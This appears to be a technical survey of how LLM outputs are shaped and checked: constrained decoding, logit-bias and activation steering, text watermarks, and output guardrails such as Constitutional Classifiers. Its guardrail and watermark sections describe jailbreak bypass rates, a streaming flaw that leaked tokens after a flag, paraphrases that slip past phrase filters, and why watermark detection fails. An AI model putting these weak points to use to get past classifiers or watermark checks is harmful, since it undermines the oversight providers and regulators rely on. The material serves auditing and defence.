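In *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026) attribute the loss of accuracy to the mask. They argue that when the retained mass Z is small, masking forces the model through a run of improbable tokens, such as an opening brace where it would have begun a sentence, and this distorts what follows. A constrained model asked to solve 3(2x − 1) = 81 returned 27, which is the value of 2x − 1, instead of 14. On 500 competition maths problems, describing the schema in the prompt lowered the accuracy of six models by between 0.2 and 5.2 points, and turning on the mask lowered it by a further 9 to 28 points.

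In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) attribute most of the loss in accuracy to the prompt. They tested six open-weight models on three reasoning benchmarks in four formats. Asking for a format in the prompt lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and masking tokens during decoding lowered it by another 1.6. Of the 39 combinations of model, task and format with a statistically significant effect, 36 already showed one with the prompt alone.

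The schemas probably explain the difference. Reddy and colleagues' example schema has only a field for the final answer, whereas Lee and colleagues' schemas put a reasoning field first. With only an answer field, an unmasked model can ignore the request and work through the problem anyway, but a masked model has to begin with the JSON and gets no chance to reason.

Both groups recommend a similar remedy, in which the model writes a free-form draft and then produces the structured answer with the draft in its context. In Reddy and colleagues' tests, this raised GSM8K accuracy under the constraint from 15% to 39% for a 1-billion-parameter model and from 86% to 95% for a 14-billion-parameter model. Lee and colleagues found that it significantly improved 42 of 72 combinations and worsened two, but used roughly twice as many tokens.

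The remedy may be unnecessary for newer commercial models. Three of the four that Lee and colleagues tested lost little or no accuracy when the prompt asked for a format. But one of the three, GPT-5.4 nano, lost 59 points on maths when OpenAI's interface enforced an XML grammar, and it wrote placeholders instead of answers.

### Why a mask cannot make a permitted answer less likely

*Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof that limits where accuracy losses can come from. The proof holds fixed the prompt and any reasoning the model has already written, and assumes that the rule permits the correct answer. Masking divides the model's probability for that answer by the product of its Z values, as in the reweighting formula above. No Z is greater than 1, so masking never lowers the answer's probability. The probability rises if the mask removes any token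 with positive probability while the answer is being generated. Under greedy decoding, the mask leaves the output unchanged if the unconstrained output already obeys the rule.

The assumption of fixed reasoning matters because a mask applied from the first token can change the reasoning too. But the same inequality holds for any complete permitted output, including its reasoning. So if the prompt and scorer stay the same, masking can lower accuracy only by forbidding outputs that the scorer would have marked correct. That fits the results of Reddy and colleagues, whose scorer in this comparison accepted right answers in any format, while the mask allowed only the JSON. For GPT-5.4 nano, either the grammar excluded most of the model's correct responses or the interface changed something besides the mask.

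A rule can also forbid correct answers by mistake. In *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026) tested a type checker for the programming language TypeScript that does not support calls to functions defined later in the file. In one task, a model tried to call isPalindrome before defining it. The mask blocked the name after "is", so the model completed it as isNaN, an existing function that tests for something else, and the program compiled but was wrong.

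Across the benchmark, this checker lowered Qwen2.5 32B's share of correct programs from 82.3% to 72.3%. It also rejected 982 of the 4,231 compiling programs that Gemma 2 2B wrote without constraints. The checker still permitted some solutions to the task and made none of them less likely, but the model had put much of its probability on solutions that the checker disallowed. In TOML, a simpler language for configuration files, a complete grammar improved correctness by 2.5% to 54%, with the largest gain for the smallest model. When Biagiola and colleagues removed features from the grammar, correctness fell by up to 97%.

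### Format, validity and reasoning constraints

Nguyen and colleagues also ran the most careful comparison so far, using eleven open models. Ten solved the tasks, and the eleventh converted free-form answers in the two-step tests. They kept the prompt and expected format the same and added constraints of three kinds:

- A format constraint enforces structure, such as a JSON object whose answer field can hold any text.
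- A validity constraint also limits the answer itself, for example to four letters or to an integer from 0 to 999.
- A reasoning constraint restricts the reasoning text, in these tests by forcing it to begin "Let's think step by step".

The table gives the percentage accuracy of six of the models on the last-letter task. In the JSON columns, the model reasons inside a JSON field. In the other columns, it reasons in ordinary text and then writes a short JSON answer, and the constraint applies only to that answer.

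| Model | JSON, no constraint | JSON, format | JSON, format and validity | Free reasoning, no constraint | Free reasoning, format | Free reasoning, format and validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 53.6 | 53.6 | 71.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0 | 35.8 | 43.8 | 42.5 | 42.6 | 56.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 75.6 | 75.6 | 79.6 | 72.0 | 72.0 | 76.4 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 60.9 | 61.6 | 69.1 | 50.1 | 63.0 | 75.5 |
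| Qwen3.5 9B | 23.1 | 86.7 | 88.9 | 87.6 | 87.6 | 92.8 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 90.4 | 92.7 | 93.3 | 93.9 | 94.7 | 95.7 |

On GSM8K and the last-letter tasks, average accuracy never fell when Nguyen and colleagues added format and validity constraints. The largest gain from a validity constraint, 17.4 points, was for Llama 3 8B with free reasoning, where the format constraint alone added nothing. But in a preliminary test on film reviews, accuracy fell by 5.6 to 9.2 points in all four models tested when the prompt asked for "Positive" or "Negative" and the constraint allowed only substitutes such as "Good" or "Bad".

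Some of the largest gains from format constraints depend on a strict scorer, which marked an answer wrong if the model wrapped valid JSON in a Markdown code fence, as chatbots often do, or reasoned in prose before giving the JSON. Nguyen and colleagues defend this scoring on the grounds that the prompt had asked for JSON alone. A more lenient scorer would have given the unconstrained models higher scores, leaving less room for the constraints to improve them.

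Some of the gains from validity constraints come from correcting how the model wrote its answer. In one case the model correctly listed the letters o, y, a and a but then wrote "oya", and the four-letter rule changed this to "oyaa". In another, the rule removed the spaces from "H E N E", which a scorer could also have done. Kurt's four-letter pattern was also a validity constraint, so some of the improvement in that test may have come from similar corrections.

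Reasoning constraints had mixed effects. The fixed opening raised Qwen3 1.7B's accuracy from 75.8% to 77.7% on GSM8K but lowered Qwen3.5 4B's from 62.2% to 55.6% on AIME 2026, a difficult maths competition. The second result is uncertain because the standard deviation across runs was as high as 5.7 points.

For some models, where the model reasoned affected accuracy far more than any constraint did. With both constraints on, Llama 3 8B scored 2% when it reasoned inside JSON and 71% when it reasoned in ordinary text. This supports the view of Lee and colleagues that asking for a format can itself lower accuracy.

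### How accuracy can hold while the distribution shifts

The no-harm proof is compatible with the skew because the two use different baselines. The proof compares masking with unconstrained decoding, while the skew is measured against the model's distribution conditioned on the rule. In the five-bit example, suppose the only correct answer is 10110. Its probability stays at 1/32 under the mask, whereas conditioning would raise it to 1/17. Masking gives all the probability of the 15 forbidden strings to 00000, which becomes 16 times as likely.

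An accuracy test on this question would show no effect from the mask, but someone using the model to generate varied test data would quickly notice that half of the outputs were identical. The mask also makes errors harder to catch, because it replaces the 15 outputs in 32 that would break the rule, which the receiving program could reject, with wrong answers that follow the rule.

### What a benchmark report has to state

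Readers learn very little from a model's name and score if the output was structured. In *Capacity, Not Format*, Fan (2026) gave GPT-4o mini the same 100 hard maths problems in four output modes. The model scored 60% in free text, 51% in the API's JSON mode, 34% when the prompt set out a long JSON schema, and 10% when the API forced it to answer through a function call. In the function-call mode, it wrote almost no reasoning.

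Token limits can matter as much as the format. Lee and colleagues found that Claude Haiku 4.5 was no less accurate on maths when it answered in JSON. In Fan's test, which used harder problems and a longer schema, the same model's accuracy fell from 88.7% to 52.5%, largely because responses ran out of tokens. With a prose prompt asking for the same content, the model scored 80.7%.

A benchmark report should include the exact prompt and schema, including the order of the fields, and state whether a mask enforced the schema and on which part of the output. It should also list any limits on the answer beyond its format, since these can supply part of the solution. It should give the sampling settings, the token limit, the share of responses that hit that limit, and the rules for extracting answers and scoring responses that do not parse. If the model wrote a draft first, the report should say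 so and count the draft's tokens.

Two control runs would make the score much easier to interpret. Repeating the test with the same prompt and scorer but no mask isolates the effect of masking, and a free-form run shows how much the request for a format lowered accuracy. Measuring the skew also requires the Z values.

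## How guided decoding reweights token probabilities

A mask can only allow or forbid tokens. That suits JSON, but it is too blunt for aims such as a politer tone or a simpler vocabulary, where hardly any word is wrong in itself. For these, a provider makes some tokens more likely and others less likely. Nearly every method of doing so fits one formula, which Camargo writes in this general form:

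q(v) ∝ p(v) × exp(λ s(v))

Here p(v) is the model's probability for token v, s(v) is a score from an outside source, λ sets the strength, and q(v) is the probability the sampler uses. The symbol ∝ means the software rescales the products to sum to 1. In practice, the software adds λ s(v) to the token's logit, which has the same effect because softmax exponentiates logits.

Suppose three tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the provider adds 1 to the logit of the third. This multiplies the third token's weight by e (about 2.718), raising it from 0.2 to 0.544, and the three weights now total 1.344. Dividing by that total gives probabilities of about 0.37, 0.22 and 0.40, so the least likely token has become the most likely. The odds between the first two are still 5 to 3. A mask is the extreme case, which adds minus infinity to the logit of every forbidden token.

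The exponential comes from maximising reward while staying close to the original model. Suppose the provider can assign a reward to any complete response. It can then maximise the average reward minus τ times the KL divergence from the model, where a larger τ penalises divergence more heavily. *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (Cohen, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard solution, which multiplies the model's probability for each response by exp(reward/τ). To sample from that distribution one token at a time, the decoder has to add to each token's logit the logarithm of the average of exp(reward/τ) over everything the model might write after that token.

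If the reward is 0 for valid outputs and minus infinity for invalid ones, this average is the probability that the model will end up producing a valid output, which is c(v) from constrained decoding. The general correction is just as hard to calculate exactly, and the methods below differ mainly in how they estimate it.

### Where the score comes from

The simplest score is a fixed bias for each token, which ignores the context. Several commercial APIs and serving engines accept a list of tokens, with an amount to add to each token's logit at every step. Cohen and colleagues learned such a list for the whole vocabulary, about 128,000 numbers for Llama 3.1 8B. They sampled responses to training questions and counted how often each token appeared in correct ones, dividing each appearance by the probability the model had given that token.

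Accuracy on 5,000 competition maths problems rose from 30.3% to 33.1%. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, it rose from 22.2% to 28.9%, but the test had only 45 questions, so the gain is three more correct answers. A second list, trained to shorten responses, cut Llama's average response from 941 tokens to 864 but made almost no difference to the length of Qwen3 4B's. The accuracy list mostly promoted layout marks, digits and a stopping phrase. It could not promote the theorem a particular problem needed, because the list is the same at every step of every problem. Being fixed also makes it the easiest kind of guidance to record, since the hash of one file identifies the whole policy.

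Methods from 2021 made the score depend on the text so far. FUDGE, by Yang and Klein, uses a classifier that reads an unfinished text and estimates the probability that the finished text will have some property, such as formality. The score is the logarithm of that probability. If the classifier's estimates for the three tokens above are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, multiplying the tokens' original probabilities by them and rescaling gives 0.23, 0.35 and 0.42. SHIM, the method that corrects the skew of masking, does the same with validity as the property.

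GeDi, by Krause and colleagues, predicts whether text is the wanted kind by using a second language model trained to write either wanted or unwanted text on request. GeDi compares how probable the text is under each request and applies Bayes' rule.

DExperts (Liu and colleagues, 2021) uses two extra models, an expert fine-tuned on text with the desired property and an anti-expert fine-tuned on text with the undesired property. A token's score is the expert's logit minus the anti-expert's. If the expert gives a token a probability of 0.4 and the anti-expert gives it 0.1, then at λ = 1 the token's weight is multiplied by four. Both extra models have to run at every step.

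*Steering Language Models Before They Speak* uses word statistics instead of extra models. Its method, SWAI, scores each token by comparing how often it occurs in, for example, elementary-level news articles and in harder versions of the same articles. At each step, it takes the model's 100 most likely tokens and adds 1.5 to the logits of the 50 with the highest scores. The added computation is a table lookup.

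With Llama 3.1 8B, a GPT-4o judge found that 84.5% of SWAI's texts had the intended reading level, compared with 37.1% for prompting, 39.0% for GeDi and 35.1% for DExperts. The comparison somewhat favors SWAI because the researchers used base models, which are not trained to follow instructions, so prompting was bound to do badly. Three human readers identified the intended level less often than GPT-4o, in 63% to 78% of texts depending on the level. SWAI's lead was smaller on politeness (77% compared with 69% for DExperts), and its text was less fluent by the usual measure.

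Accuracy on reading level depended a good deal on the strength of the bias. It was 64.7% with a bias of 1.0, peaked at 1.5 and fell at 2.0 and 2.5. The choice of table mattered even more. When the researchers aimed for elementary text but loaded another level's table, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 9.5%. A reader could therefore learn almost nothing about the bias's effect from a log that gives its size but omits the table. A fuller log could also include what the researchers recorded at every step, which was whether the chosen token had received the bias and whether the bias had changed which token ranked first. *DLM-SWAI* (2026) applies the same kind of table to diffusion language models.

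Some methods reweight tokens using a reward model or a value model. A reward model rates finished responses, so it gives poor guidance halfway through a sentence. ARGS, an early method, applied a reward model to unfinished text. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering*, instead trained a value model, which estimates the reward a response will eventually earn if it continues from a given token. On general instructions, Qwen3 1.7B had an average reward of 1.81 without guidance, −9.57 with ARGS and 5.53 with the value model.

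Hu and colleagues' main finding is that guiding every token is wasteful and sometimes harmful. They applied the value model only where the model was uncertain, which they defined as the entropy of its next-token distribution (a measure of how spread out the probabilities are) exceeding a threshold. Guiding between 20% and 80% of tokens gave the best results. Guiding about 20% matched the quality of generating eight responses and keeping the best, with roughly a quarter of the computation. The reward model that scored the responses came from the same series as the one that supplied the training signal, which could inflate the gains, though they saw the same relative trends when GPT-4o did the scoring.

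If a provider guides only the steps where entropy crosses a threshold, a rerun could guide different tokens, because logits vary slightly between runs. An auditor would therefore need a record of which tokens the provider guided. Guidance takes up most of the running time in diffusion language models, so *FastGuide* (2026) computes it once and reuses it for several tokens, which complicates the record further.

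| Method | Score for a token | Extra work at each step |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed logit bias | A constant | One addition per listed token |
| SWAI | A constant for the top-scoring half of 100 candidates | A table lookup |
| FUDGE | Log of the predicted chance of the property | A classifier run on the candidates |
| GeDi | Log of the probability of the wanted class | A second language model |
| DExperts | Expert logit minus anti-expert logit | Two more language models |
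| Value guidance | Expected reward after the token | A value model, often as large as the main model |

The formula allows the score to reward anything. *Reward Guided Decoding for Generative Recommendation* (2026) derives the same expression for systems that generate recommendations, with business feedback as the reward. A provider could use it with the same kind of reward in a general-purpose assistant.

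### Why a soft shift is harder to notice than a ban

A ban prevents some outputs from ever occurring, which creates a boundary that a tester can find. Camargo points out that a soft shift creates no such boundary because every output remains possible and only the frequencies change.

Detecting a banned token takes far fewer samples than detecting a small logit bias. Suppose an auditor knows that the model gives a token a probability of 0.2 and can draw from the same context as often as necessary. If the provider has banned the token, 21 draws are enough, since an unmodified model would avoid it that many times in a row less than 1% of the time. If the provider has instead added 0.1 to the token's logit, its probability rises only to 0.216, and a test with the same 1% false-alarm rate needs about 7,800 draws for a 90% chance of detecting the change. A bias of 1 takes around 60 draws. But auditors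 rarely know the model's own probability, and even a clear shift in the output does not identify its source.

Logit changes also add no text to the context, so they take up no tokens and can't leak the way a hidden system prompt sometimes does when users get a model to repeat it.

A soft shift is easier to undo than a mask if the provider logs the raw and adjusted probabilities of every delivered token. An auditor can then weight each output by the product of its tokens' ratios of raw to adjusted probability, p/q, as with the Z values. In the three-token example, the weights are 1.344 for the first two tokens and 0.494 for the third, which turn 0.37, 0.22 and 0.40 back into 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Because no probability has gone to zero, this recovers the model's whole distribution, whereas the same calculation after a mask recovers only the part that the rule permits. The other limits on reweighting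 with Z values still apply.

### Steering activations

Activation steering applies the same idea earlier in the computation. The provider typically runs the model on contrasting prompts, such as polite and rude ones, takes the difference between the resulting activations, and adds a multiple of that difference while the model generates text. A change made after the last layer is exactly a logit bias. In the customer-service example, adding (−0.5, 0.5) to the activations changed the logit for "look up order" by 2.0 × (−0.5) + 1.0 × 0.5 = −0.5, which is the token's score. If the change is made earlier, the remaining layers transform it, so its effect on each token varies with the context and nobody sets it directly. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) therefore measures the effect as the change in the log-probability gap between a target answer and an alternative.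 A log of raw and adjusted probabilities would not show activation steering, because the raw logits already include its effect. The record would have to give the added vector, its strength and the layer.

### Watermarks, a reweighting that a key holder can detect

Statistical watermarks use the same formula with a score designed to leave evidence in the output. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping et al., 2023) describes the best-known version. At each step, the software seeds a random number generator with a hash of the previous token, uses the generator to put a fraction γ of the vocabulary on a "green list", and adds a constant δ to the logit of every green token. The score is 1 for green tokens and 0 for the rest. The list changes from step to step, so the watermark doesn't consistently favour any particular word.

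Anyone who knows the hash function and any secret key can rebuild the lists and count the green tokens, without access to the model. Text written in ignorance of the lists should contain a fraction γ of them. For G green tokens out of T, the test statistic is

z = (G − γT) / √(T γ (1 − γ))

In a 200-token text with γ = 0.5, chance alone gives about 100 green tokens, with a standard deviation of 7.07. A threshold of z = 4 corresponds to about 128 green tokens, which unwatermarked text exceeds about 3 times in 100,000. In tests with δ = 2, watermarked texts averaged 159.5 green tokens (z = 8.4), and the detector detected 98.4% of them. The watermark can be detectable even in a short passage. In one 36-token example, where the green list covered a quarter of the vocabulary, 28 tokens were green compared with the 9 expected by chance, so z was above 7.

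The watermark is weak where the text is predictable. A δ of 2 multiplies the odds of choosing a green token by 7.4, but a token outside the green list with an original probability of 0.999 still has a probability of 0.993 afterwards. Most of the texts that Kirchenbauer and colleagues failed to detect were predictable in this way, often because the model had memorised them.

Google's SynthID-Text, described in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024), watermarks text without favouring any token on average. It draws candidate tokens from the model's distribution and pairs them in a knockout tournament. A secret key and the last four tokens determine a score of 0 or 1 for each candidate. The candidate with the higher score wins, and ties are broken at random. The winners are then paired again and given new scores, usually for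 30 rounds in total.

In one round of the three-token example, if only the third token scores 1, it wins whenever it appears in either of two draws. Its probability is therefore 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, and the first two tokens have probabilities of 0.40 and 0.24. If only the third token scores 0, the three probabilities are 0.60, 0.36 and 0.04. These two cases average to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and averaging over all possible scores gives the same result. However, a fixed key still makes repeated answers to the same prompt somewhat more alike.

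Google compared about 20 million Gemini responses with and without the watermark and found no significant difference in users' ratings. In a separate test on a smaller model, tournament sampling increased the time per token by 0.57%.

Watermarks became much more common in August 2026, when Article 50 of the EU AI Act began to require providers to mark generated content so that software can detect it. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, Claude models launched in the EU on or after August 2 mark their text from launch. Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026) report in *Watermarks Without Verification* that Anthropic based its method on SynthID-Text. They ran the open-source SynthID-Text code on two open models because nobody outside Anthropic could test the deployed version.

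On prose, the watermark affected quality no more than a change of random seed. On programming problems, it made no measurable difference to one model's share of correct programs and lowered the other's from 63.8% to 60.7%. Detection was much weaker than in the 2023 green-list tests, where the rate was 98.4%. With a false-positive rate of 1%, the detector caught 39% of 200-token prose passages and 56% to 59% of 400-token ones. On code it did little better than chance, and more than a quarter of the programs were identical with and without the watermark. Detection was weaker partly because SynthID-Text in this mode does not distort the token distribution, as a green list with δ = 2 does. Newer models also tend to put more probability on a single next token, so the watermark has less influence on which token is chosen.

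### What a detected watermark leaves open

Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) describes the watermark as a way of judging how likely Claude was to have been involved in writing a text. The watermark can be present even if a person wrote the text and Claude edited it, so detecting it does not establish that Claude was the original author.

A positive result also does not show whether the provider used other interventions. SynthID-Text starts from the distribution left after temperature, top-k and top-p, and Dathathri and colleagues define "non-distortionary" relative to that distribution. If the provider had also banned some words or added a bias towards others, the watermark would preserve the altered distribution equally well, and the detector would return the same kind of score. The score would not show that a filter had later removed a sentence, because the remaining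 tokens can still carry enough of the signal.

A negative watermark test is just as hard to interpret, because the text may be short, predictable or paraphrased. A strict JSON schema also weakens the watermark, since a token carries no signal when it is the only one allowed. The provider might also switch the watermark off for predictable text, and Nemecek and colleagues note that no provider discloses whether it does.

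Much also depends on the detector. SynthID-Text's original design includes a trained detector, but *TextSeal* (2026) replaces it with a z-test, on the grounds that legal or regulatory uses need a false-positive rate that does not depend on the training data. *Watermarking* (2026) proposes calibrating detectors with separate limits for two errors: attributing a text to a model that did not generate it, and failing to identify a text that the model did generate.

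For now, outsiders cannot check any of this on the deployed systems. The provider holds the keys, sets the threshold and decides who may run the detector. It could also give each customer a different key and trace a text by finding which key matches, although the published scheme carries no information about the user. Neither the provider nor its critics can show by experiment whether this is happening, so Nemecek and colleagues call for independent audits of how providers manage their keys. Other schemes would at least let anyone with a public key check for a watermark without being able to forge one.

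## How output guardrails block, rewrite and reroute responses

Logit changes act on one token at a time, but many policies concern meaning that only becomes clear over a sentence or a whole answer. Providers enforce those policies with guardrails. These change which answers reach the user, and sometimes which model or program writes them, but they usually leave the model's probabilities unchanged.

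### Checks on the request and the answer

The data company Databricks sells a gateway that sits between a customer's application and a model. Its *Configure guardrails for Unity AI Gateway endpoints* describes a typical sequence. An input check reads the request first. If the request passes, the model answers, and an output check reads the finished answer before the application receives it. Each check is a language model prompted with one policy, such as a ban on hate speech.

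At each stage the blocking checks run in parallel, and the first one to trigger ends the request with an error. If they all pass, a sanitising check may edit the text, for example by replacing an email address with "[EMAIL]". An operator can run a check in log mode, which records the result and changes nothing. Sanitising a request has wider effects than sanitising an answer, because it changes the model's context.

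A check may receive only part of the text that the model reads. Databricks' checks receive only the latest message, without the system prompt, earlier turns or attachments. The checks on Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 cover everything the model reads, including files and web search results, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*. A passage in a search result can therefore trigger a check. To rerun a check, an auditor needs the exact text it received.

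### How a score becomes an action

Llama Guard, which Meta released in 2023, is the best-known separate classifier. Meta fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to label prompts and responses as safe or unsafe. *DynaGuard* (2025) notes that Llama Guard was trained on a fixed list of risks, such as violence and self-harm, and adapts poorly to policies that cover other risks. The third version uses Llama 3.1 8B, according to *ExpGuard* (2026). That paper also lists half a dozen similar classifiers from other groups.

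The label is a token, so softmax gives it a probability, and an operator can use the probability of "unsafe" as a score. The system acts when the score is above a threshold the operator chooses. Lowering the threshold raises recall, the share of harmful text that the check catches, but also raises the false-positive rate, the share of harmless text that it flags.

Qwen3Guard, a newer family of classifiers, has the labels "safe", "unsafe" and "controversial", the last for content that some policies forbid and others allow. The Qwen Team (2025), in its *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, found such content by training models on different proportions of safe and unsafe examples and collecting the cases where the models disagreed. Strict mode treats controversial content as unsafe, and loose mode treats it as safe.

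The Qwen Team measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines recall with the share of flags that are correct. Switching the 8-billion-parameter version from strict to loose mode raised its F1 from 68.9 to 82.8 on one set of prompts and lowered it from 91.4 to 76.0 on another. The published average of 90.0 over seven sets uses the better mode's score on each. With either mode used throughout, the average is about 86, which is what an operator who has to pick one in advance should expect. That is higher than Llama Guard 3's 79.4 but slightly lower than the 87.0 of PolyGuard, a competing classifier.

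In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic researchers Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried combinations of thresholds for an input and an output classifier. They kept the combination that caught the most jailbreak attempts (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards) within set limits on false positives. The false-positive rate could rise by at most 0.5 percentage points on multi-turn chats from WildChat, a public collection of conversations, and could be at most 5% on single-turn chats.

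A provider may also accept many more false positives. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company sets its classifiers to trigger on some requests that it knows are probably benign. It calls this a safety margin, and made the margin much larger for Claude Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that when a journalist asked the model "What is protein?" during launch week, the system switched to a weaker model. By the time the article appeared, the same question got a normal answer.

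At the end of June Anthropic added a classifier that blocks one reported bypass in over 99% of cases but also flags routine coding more often. In August it rewrote the rules for biology and retrained the classifier, which cut biology-related switches by about 85%, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). The model was still called "Fable 5" after both changes, so a record of only the model's name and the prompt would not show which policy applied.

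### Checking text while it streams

Chat services usually send an answer in small chunks while the model is still writing, so a check on the finished answer comes too late to block text the user has already read.

*FreoStream* (2026) formally describes a guardrail that works token by token. At each step, the guardrail uses the user's request and the answer so far to label the newest token safe or unsafe, then either lets the answer continue or blocks it. It may have to decide before the model has generated the words that would show whether the answer is safe. *SentGuard* (2026) holds text in a buffer until a sentence is complete, checks that sentence while the model continues writing, and releases it only if it passes.

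*Predict, Don't React* (2026) instead scores a partial answer by how harmful its likely continuations are, much as c(v) in constrained decoding measures the chance that a partial output will end up valid. Such a check can stop an answer before it contains anything harmful, so an auditor who reads only the delivered part may find nothing wrong with it.

Even exact rules have a timing problem. In *Withholding the Completing Chunk*, Frost (2026) works through a rule that blocks any answer containing both "color" and "shape" as whole words. The answer arrives in four chunks:

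| New chunk | Text so far | "color" present? | "shape" present? | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| color | color | Yes, for now | No | Release |
| s | colors | No | No | Release |
| color | colors color | Yes | No | Release |
| shape | colors color shape | Yes | Yes, for now | Withhold |

The first match disappears when the next chunk turns "color" into "colors". The last match could have disappeared the same way, but the filter has to decide before it releases the chunk.

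Frost's filter remembers its position in each pattern, so it does not rescan the whole answer every time. Frost proves that the filter withholds the same chunk as a full rescan would, and found no mismatch in 101,653 test cases. On a text of 16,384 characters in 64-character chunks, the filter took 30.2 milliseconds and rescanning took 96.6. With 512-character chunks, rescanning was faster, taking 12.4 milliseconds to the filter's 29.4. The guarantee covers only the listed patterns, so a paraphrase passes.

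In the example, the user receives "colors color". If the same text had arrived as one chunk, the user would have received nothing. To reconstruct what the user read, an auditor therefore needs the chunk boundaries as well as the rule and the model's full output, and some assurance that the server stopped when it should have. In one test by Sharma and colleagues, a flaw in the deployment let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer.

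### Constitutional Classifiers

Two papers from Anthropic describe a production guardrail in unusual detail. For the 2025 version, Sharma and colleagues wrote a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and restricted content. The list permits explanations of high-school chemistry, for example, but not content on purifying restricted chemicals. The researchers used a language model to generate training examples from the list, then trained the input and output classifiers on them.

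After every token, the output classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and the system stops the answer if the estimate crosses a threshold. Since a stopped answer cannot resume, training gradually shifts from using the score at the current token to using the highest score so far.

A version aimed at chemical weapons refused more than 95% of jailbreak attempts of kinds left out of its training, while the model alone refused 14%. It raised the cost of running the model by 23.7%. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. An earlier prototype, which also covered biological, nuclear and radiological weapons, refused about 44% of traffic. Better training and new thresholds reduced that to 1.74%.

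*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) then rebuilt the system in three steps. The first step replaced the input and output classifiers with one "exchange" classifier that reads the answer together with the request. A reply such as "yes, the second one" is impossible to judge without the question. The exchange classifier was more accurate but took 50% more compute to run.

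Next they added a first stage that uses little compute, screens all traffic and passes about 10% of it to a larger classifier. Anthropic explains in its summary of the work that the first stage can raise more false alarms because a flag leads to a second check rather than a refusal.

The last step replaced the first stage with a linear probe. The probe takes a weighted sum of the guarded model's activations, using learned weights, and converts this score, z, into a probability with the sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). The model has already computed the activations, so the probe adds very little computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate about 377,000 operations per token for a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model, compared with 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier.

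The labels used to train the probe apply to whole exchanges, but a harmful exchange and a harmless one can start with the same innocent paragraph. Ordinary training would push the probe's score for that paragraph towards 50%. To avoid this, Cunningham and colleagues gave more weight to the positions where the probe's score was highest, so a low score on the innocent opening of a harmful exchange adds almost nothing to the training loss.

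They also averaged the raw score over 16 tokens to stop a single odd token from blocking an answer. If one token scores 8 and the other fifteen score −2, the average is about −1.4, well on the harmless side. The deployed system uses a running average, which needs less memory.

When the probe's score crosses its threshold, a second classifier, fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, scores the exchange too. The final score is

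z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

Suppose the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −3. The final score is −0.25, or a probability of 0.44, so with a threshold of 0.5 the answer would go through. The probe alone would have given 0.88 and blocked it. To check this decision, an auditor would need both scores and the threshold. Recomputing the probe's score would also require running the guarded model, because the probe takes the model's activations as input, not text.

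| System | Compute cost (first row = 100) | Production traffic refused | Serious bypasses per million attack attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 18.7 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 8.9 |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.036% | 8.8 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 0.050% | 5.1 |

People can evade every kind of guardrail, including this one. The last figure in the table is based on a single success in about 198,000 attempts, so the ranking of the last three systems is uncertain.

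The saving in compute is large, with Anthropic putting the final system's use at about 1% of the compute needed to serve Claude Opus 4. The drop in refusals looks smaller than the 87% Anthropic reports. That percentage compares the final system's 0.05% refusal rate with the original system's 0.38% from 2025, which came from a different sample and a different constitution. Compared with the 0.073% in the table, the drop is about a third, and both intermediate systems refused less than the final one. The 0.05% also comes from a month-long shadow deployment, in which the classifiers scored real traffic without acting on it.

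### What each action does to the served distribution

Suppose a customer asks a bank's assistant about a payment, and the model has four possible answers. The bank forbids card numbers, so the output check flags the two answers that contain one, which have a combined probability of 0.2. The table shows what the customer would receive under four actions. For rerouting, suppose a second model gives the first two answers a probability of 0.4 each and returns "I can't see payments" the rest of the time.

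| Text delivered | Model alone | Block | Resample | Redact | Reroute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It went through | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.625 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| It is pending | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.375 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Card 4417 was charged | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Card 4417 was declined | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Standard refusal | 0 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Card [NUMBER] was charged | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
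| Card [NUMBER] was declined | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 |
| I can't see payments | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.04 |

**Blocking** leaves the probability of each permitted answer unchanged and gives the combined probability of the blocked answers to a single refusal message. The refusal is the same whether the model had written "charged" or "declined", so nobody can recover the original answer from it. If the check interrupts a stream, the user instead gets the start of an answer, cut off where the model probably would not have stopped. An input check is cruder because it acts before the model writes anything, so a flagged prompt always gets the refusal.

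**Resampling** discards a flagged answer and generates another until one passes the check. This is rejection sampling, so it gives the model's distribution conditioned on passing, without the skew that token masks cause. Here 80% of answers pass, so the service needs 1.25 attempts on average.

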